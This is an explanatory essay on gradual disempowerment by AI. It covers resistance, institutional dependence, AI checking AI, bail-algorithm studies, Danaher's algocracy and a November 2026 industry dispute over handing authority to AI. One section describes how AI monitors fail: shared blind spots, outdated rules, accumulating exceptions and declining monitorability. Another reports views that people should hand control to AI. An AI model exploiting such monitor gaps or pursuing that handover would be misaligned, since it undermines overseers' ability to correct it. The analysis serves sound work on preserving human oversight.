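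### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their scenario, losses of influence cause further losses (positive feedback) but never provoke people to resist (negative feedback). Jedlička regards this as technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adjusts. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, make a related complaint about forecasts of human-level AI. They say these forecasts treat it as a solvent that will dissolve human institutions.

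People have resisted AI's use with critical data in several cases. For example, King County refused AI-written police reports, California required first drafts to be kept, and Railway lengthened its delay on deletions. All three happened within about two years of the tools' arrival, and none required most of the public to understand AI.

However, each example involved an institution with the power to refuse and a harm that someone could see. The subpostmasters had neither, and waited about twenty years. Gradual disempowerment would produce many small losses that look like improvements at the time, such as a faster refund or a shorter queue.

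Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist economic change by asking the state for protection, but think this could backfire. If AI replaced most paid work and the government supported everyone from taxes on AI companies, the government would no longer need revenue from its citizens' income, while they would depend on it completely. Everyone's rent would then depend on a benefits record, as it does for Denise Harker, the disability claimant in the earlier examples.

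Jedlička doesn't expect a good outcome either. People might act on what they believe AI will do, much as customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Such reactions could stop the gradual loss of control, or they could lead to serious conflict before AI is powerful enough to take over anything. The criticism is a reason to think a smooth loss of control is less likely, but it isn't an equally strong reason to expect lasting human control.

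### Did institutions ever serve people that well?

Another objection is that the argument assumes institutions used to treat people better than they did. The Dutch tax authority depended on parents' taxes and on thousands of employees who could have refused to take part, yet it ruined families over small mistakes. The Post Office needed subpostmasters to run its branches and still prosecuted them. If institutions treated people they needed this way, being needed can't have protected them much.

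Harker's case raises the same doubt. The state pays disability benefit to people who can't work and who pay little tax, so it can't be doing this because it needs their labour. Voters support the benefit because they care about disabled people or might become disabled themselves, and those reasons would still hold after automation.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions' need for people has limited how bad things could get, though they don't claim that institutions have ever served people fully or fairly. Even a dictator needs soldiers who follow orders and workers who turn up, and regimes that fail to meet basic needs have tended to collapse. On this view, the Dutch and British scandals happened within that limit, which AI could remove.

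They could answer that the voters who support Harker's benefit have influence partly because the state needs them. A government that no longer needed their taxes or cooperation could cut her benefit at less risk to itself, however much those voters cared. This is plausible, but votes and laws have often done more than reflect economic power. Parliaments have extended rights to children, prisoners and people too ill to work, none of whom had much to bargain with.

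The objection therefore weakens the first premise without removing it. If courts, elections and a free press were mainly responsible for correcting past abuses, people who want to keep control should worry most about whether those bodies can still obtain and understand the records, and less about how many clerks the tax authority employs.

### Could well-aligned AI help people resist?

AI makes officials cheaper to replace, but also cheaper to monitor. A journalist with a good AI system could read every published tax ruling and notice that refusals had doubled in one region. Harker's own assistant could compare the agency's summary with her hospital letter, find the missing words "on a good day" and draft her appeal in minutes. This kind of help is new, and it will improve along with the systems it is meant to monitor. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates that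 represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with the pace of competition.

Their main worry is that an AI system can be loyal to its user and still add to the drift. If Harker's assistant makes appeals easier, the agency will receive more of them and may buy its own AI, loyal to the agency, to answer them. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in fields such as legal services, gains from AI often lead to this kind of arms race and bring society little benefit.

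A delegate could also take over the judgement it was meant to support. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains power over outcomes as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. A test before launch may show that no single answer could do much harm, but the system's answers after launch shape how much the user relies on it. By her tenth letter from the agency, Harker may send whatever her assistant has written without questioning it.

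Aligned AI largely addresses the worry that nobody will notice the drift, but it does less for people who notice and can't act. Harker's assistant can find the error only if the agency has to show her the documents, and the appeal helps her only if the panel can change the decision. Laws can secure both rights, and would probably be easier to pass while institutions still need people.

### Can AI check AI on people's behalf?

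AI already checks other AI better than people do in some settings, as Anthropic's study of dangerous commands found. If AI systems come to make millions of decisions a day, other AI systems will have to do most of the checking, because people can't review that many.

Companies that develop AI already use it to monitor their own coding agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. At OpenAI, an AI model reviews about 99.9% of what the company's internal coding agents do and returns results roughly half an hour later. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week from a similar system. Staff may already have accepted the code by the time a warning arrives.

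The researchers found weaknesses that would also affect a tax authority. When a company introduces a new model, the monitoring rules are still based on the old model's behavior until someone updates them. Staff also remove rules that have never flagged a real problem and grant exceptions that accumulate, though each decision seems sensible when they make it.

A checker that shares the system's blind spots also catches far fewer errors than its average score suggests. Suppose an agency's system gets 50 claims wrong each day and an AI checker catches 90% of the errors, leaving 5. If a new version makes the same number of errors, but half come from a misreading that the checker shares, the checker will miss those 25 and about 2 or 3 of the others, leaving roughly 28. Managers would see fewer warnings than before and could easily mistake that for an improvement.

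Christiano anticipated a harder version of this problem. He compared efforts to suppress AI systems that seek influence to an immune system. These efforts depend on the checker knowing or understanding something that the system being checked doesn't. If only AI can keep up, people have to automate the checks too, and the automated checks then come under the same pressures as the systems they are meant to control.

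Recent findings from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, support this concern. Monitorability is how well overseers can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers typically have one advanced AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In May, the institute's *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews and other evidence to map how oversight might erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reported that many of the properties that make advanced models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

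The finding is evidence against the idea that AI oversight will improve automatically as AI improves. But it concerns the most advanced models and doesn't show that monitoring has failed. Developers might reverse the trend by training models differently or finding new kinds of evidence, though UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

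Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic because they think people can control AI without making it fully trustworthy. Narrow permissions, separate backups and independent records can work without anyone reading the system's reasoning, as long as people are able to put them in place and enforce them.

AI can do most of the checking without taking control away from people, as long as people choose what it checks, test it with errors they planted themselves, and can replace it. An authority that buys a system and its checker from the same supplier, and has no staff who can test either, has given up control over both.

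### Signs that would favour one side

There is still no agreed way to measure any of this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal definition, and that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have already given up authority. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, describes a NIST report that found no validated methods or agreed metrics even for monitoring ordinary AI systems in use. RAND's proposal to count who can settle a decision is one starting point. The signs below are cruder, but institutions could start recording most of them now.

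| Sign | Would favour gradual disempowerment | Would favour lasting human control |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Officers correct fewer and fewer planted errors | Officers still correct most planted errors as real ones become rare |
| Time per decision | It falls even for difficult cases | Time saved on easy cases goes to difficult ones |
| Return to human operation | Drills fail, or institutions stop holding them | Institutions switch off faulty systems and cope |
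| Response to a failure | The institution only adds more AI | It also changes rules, staff or suppliers |
| Laws on human review | Countries weaken them to keep up with rivals | Countries with strict laws stay competitive |
| Labour's share of income | It falls for years and voters lose influence | It holds, or voters keep their influence despite a fall |

The first sign uses planted errors because a falling override rate could mean that the system has improved. Labour's share of income is also ambiguous, but it is easy to track. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it has stayed at around 60% of US output for over a century, so a long decline would be a clear break with the past.

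Successful returns to human operation would be the best evidence against the claim that people can't regain lost control. Poland's job centres stopped using an algorithm to sort job seekers after about five years, and advisers who still knew the work carried on without it. But that was a simple system in one service, and a stronger test would be a tax authority or hospital that had relied on AI for ten years, switched it off because of a fault and kept working at a slower pace. If several such institutions tried this and had to turn the faulty system back on, Kulveit and colleagues' forecast would look much more like an account of what was already happening.

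These comparisons need early measurements. If an agency first tests its officers in 2036, it may find that they catch 30% of planted errors, but it won't know whether they used to catch more.

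## Should people keep the final say where AI decides better?

Even if people can keep the final say over AI systems, doing so may lead to more wrong decisions, and sometimes to deaths. Suppose a hospital's AI system misses 2 emergencies in every 1,000 patients, and letting nurses overrule it raises that to 3. In a hospital that sees 100,000 patients a year, the nurses' final say causes 100 more missed emergencies a year. Anyone who defends giving nurses the final say has to explain what those patients gain in return.

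### What the bail study measured

The best-known estimate of the harm human judgement can do comes from bail decisions in New York City. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of how the defendant will behave if released. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a model on arrests from 2008 to 2013 to make the same prediction.

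Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, which makes it hard to tell whether the model would have done better than the judges. But the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. The lenient judges released many people whom stricter judges would have jailed, so the researchers could see how those people behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what they would have done.

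*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, summarises simulations in which a model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The model could also have reduced racial disparities. The judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk, partly because they gave too much weight to the current charge and so tended to release high-risk defendants arrested for minor offences.

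These results support handing decisions over to the model because it was both more accurate and more consistent, but no court used it. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, and that replacing them with an algorithm where they made those mistakes would improve decisions. Whether the algorithm should replace them in every case depended on the relative weight given to avoiding crime and avoiding jail.

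Other algorithms have done worse than judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial of 1,891 bail hearings in Wisconsin. In about half of them, the judge saw a recommendation based on a simple risk score, calculated from age and criminal history. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge didn't, but the judge made about as many mistakes either way. Always following the recommendation would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it.

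The Wisconsin score was much cruder than the New York model, so the trial doesn't refute Kleinberg's results. But it shows that a court would have to test its own system before claiming that the system decides better than its judges.

### When overruling the system makes things worse

In one large US city, about 90% of judges got worse results than an algorithm when they overruled its recommendations on which defendants to release before trial, though some did better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge's results with what the algorithm alone would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random.

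The other 10% beat the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after another defendant, released before trial, was arrested for a serious violent crime.

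A court could let only the better judges overrule the algorithm, but it would first have to identify them. The better judges had similar experience and politics to the others, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. Courts can at least find out whether released defendants return. If a benefits agency refuses Denise Harker's disability claim, no later event will prove how badly her back was injured, so the agency will find it harder to show whether its officers or its AI system decides better.

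### Danaher's threat of algocracy

A more accurate prediction doesn't determine how it should be used. The New York model could have been used to reduce crime, reduce jailing or do some of both, and the data can't show which is best. Someone has to choose, and the people affected can reasonably claim a say.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), makes a broader argument about legitimacy, the property that gives a public body the right to impose its decisions on people. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. It doesn't require machines to seize power. His argument has two premises:

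1. A legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.

This reliance therefore threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions improve. Danaher compares it to rule by experts, which can also produce good decisions for reasons most people can't follow. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns goods to any free space. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher thinks this kind of general understanding is not enough when the state uses force against someone. A person accused of tax evasion should be able to examine and challenge the factors that led to the accusation, not merely learn that the system usually picks the right people.

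Danaher thinks results matter as well as procedures, so he doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. He says they can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and might be less biased than officials. But he doubts that human review solves the problem. Reviewers may be unable to follow a complex system, and if only a few experts can, power passes to them. Giving everyone a personal AI assistant might not help either. In chess, the strongest human players didn't make the best teams with computers because they were too inclined to overrule the computer.

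*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. The paper also expresses doubt that algorithms have such duties in the relevant sense. But the agency that uses an algorithm still has them. If Harker can't find out why she scored 42, she can't use her right to appeal, and the agency is responsible for that whether an officer or a program produced the score.

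### What if the AI explains itself well?

Much of Danaher's case depends on algorithms being hard to understand. If the agency's system were more accurate than its officers and gave each claimant a true, complete and readable explanation, Harker would understand her refusal better than if a hurried officer had signed it. The demand for reasons would then no longer be an argument for a human decision-maker.

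The case for a human appeal panel would also be weaker. If the panel behaved like most of the judges in Angelova's study, it would overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones. An accurate system could also consider any new evidence Harker had, such as a letter from her physiotherapist.

Other reasons for human authority would remain. Harker might accept that 42 is the right score under the current rules and still argue that the rules are cruel. That disagreement is about what the system should aim for, and a more accurate system would only apply the same rules more reliably. People also need to keep testing whether the system is more accurate, using evidence that doesn't come from it or its supplier. And voters need someone they can remove from office if the rules turn out badly.

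An agency could automate many individual decisions without losing legitimacy, provided people can still change the rules and correct the results. Harker, for example, didn't choose the officer who handles her case, and she only supplies evidence for the decision. Her influence comes mostly from elections, courts and the right to challenge the result.

If an AI system makes fewer errors than people, that is a strong reason to automate a decision when people agree on its aim and can measure the results, but it does little to justify letting the system choose the aim.

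### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. On 25 November, the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper that summarised the report, unnamed sources told Axios that some Anthropic employees believed people would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. NDTV Profit reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who held it thought a handover would be good.

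Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that curing cancer in exchange for all human control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", and neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will to AI. In a post that NDTV Profit reproduces, he compared government by AI to autocracy, whose supporters have long claimed that it makes better decisions. He doubted that claim, but argued that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security.

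Amodei separated this from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called his view of automating such tasks mixed. He expected it to save many lives, but saw reasons to limit it, for example where AI builds more powerful AI or puts many people out of work. He also argued that rival companies sold similar products while repeating slogans about human control. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

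The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* points out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. He told *The New York Times* in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would become leaders and give people orders, though this doesn't show that he wanted it to happen. The February remark fits his distinction if he meant tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan, but not if he meant deciding which patient gets the last intensive-care bed.

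The dispute is weak evidence of what any of these companies will do. Axios relied on unnamed sources for the views of some employees, and those views may differ from company policy. The executives were also competitors with products to sell, and Anthropic had gone public just a week before.

### A benefit score is both a task and an act of government

Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to distinguish machines governing people from machines doing more of people's work. This is especially hard with critical data. For example, an agency that buys software to score disability claims is automating a task, but the score also helps determine whether the state pays someone's rent.

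Harker's claim contains several decisions, and accuracy settles only some of them.

| Decision | What accuracy can settle |
|---|---|
| Whether the summary should include "on a good day" | All of it, because anyone can compare the summary with the hospital letter |
| How severe her injury is | Much of it, though experts may disagree |
| Whether to judge her on good days or typical days | Nothing, unless the law already gives an answer |
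| Whether to pay claimants who score at least 50 | Nothing, because it depends on whom the public wants to support |

The third decision could easily pass to the software without anybody noticing. If the law doesn't mention good days and the system counts them for every claimant, the system has in effect made a rule that Parliament never passed. Officers also fill gaps in the law, but they will probably do so differently from one another, which gives claimants something to appeal against. A system that fills a gap the same way every time leaves no inconsistency for claimants to notice or challenge.

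The agency could leave this decision to people without having them score every claim. It could require the system to report questions that the rules don't answer, have officials answer them publicly, and then let the system apply the answers. This would work only for questions the system recognised, so officers would still need to read some claims themselves.

### Decisions that governments have reserved for people

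Governments have started to name decisions that people, rather than AI, must make. On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and created no way to check that either country complied.

The case for leaving the decision to launch a nuclear strike to a president is that nobody can reverse a strike or compensate most of its victims, and a mistake could leave no one able to correct the system that made it. This applies even if a machine would decide more accurately.

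But the statement covers the decision to use the weapons, not the data behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system warned of five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. A president who had a few minutes to respond and only an AI system's conclusion that an attack was under way would have the final say but little basis for doubting the warning.

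A newer British proposal is much broader. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

Almost every government could endorse human control in general but disagree about what it requires. One might have an official sign each refusal of benefits, while another might let software refuse claims under rules that Parliament can change. The compact would be easier to enforce if it named particular decisions, as the nuclear statement does, and specified what the person making them must be able to see and change.

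### Can people take delegated authority back?

Parliament already delegates most decisions to officials and keeps its authority because it can change their powers or remove them. Delegating to AI could work the same way. But a legal power to withdraw the delegation is only formal authority if using it would do too much harm. A minister who knows that Harker's agency, in the earlier example, would fall 800 claims further behind every day without its system may well keep a faulty system running.

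The power to withdraw an AI system is real only if the people who hold it can find out that something is wrong, have another way to do the work, and can act before the damage becomes permanent. They also need to be able to reopen past decisions, since switching off the system doesn't undo its wrongful refusals. Harker still needs her own right to challenge her refusal, even if Parliament can withdraw the system, because most voters might be happy with a system that had treated her badly.

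Parliament could make revocation easier by having the system's authority expire after, say, two years unless Parliament renewed it. Supporters would then have to show regularly that the system still worked. Renewal could become a formality, though, especially if the agency had no staff left to take over from the system.

A stronger safeguard would be to withdraw the system from a few offices at a time, in rotation, and have officers there decide real claims without it. This would keep their skills in use but cause more errors. Suppose the system gets 2% of claims wrong and officers working alone get 10% wrong. If officers decided 100 of the agency's 1,000 daily claims, they would make about 10 mistakes a day instead of the system's 2. Those 8 extra mistakes a day would add up to about 2,000 over 250 working days.

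The agency could prevent many of these errors by running the system on the same claims afterwards and having a second officer settle any disagreements before a decision took effect. It could also give officers fewer claims, though they would then get less practice. Some errors would probably remain, and Parliament would have to decide how many to accept in order to keep the power to switch the system off.
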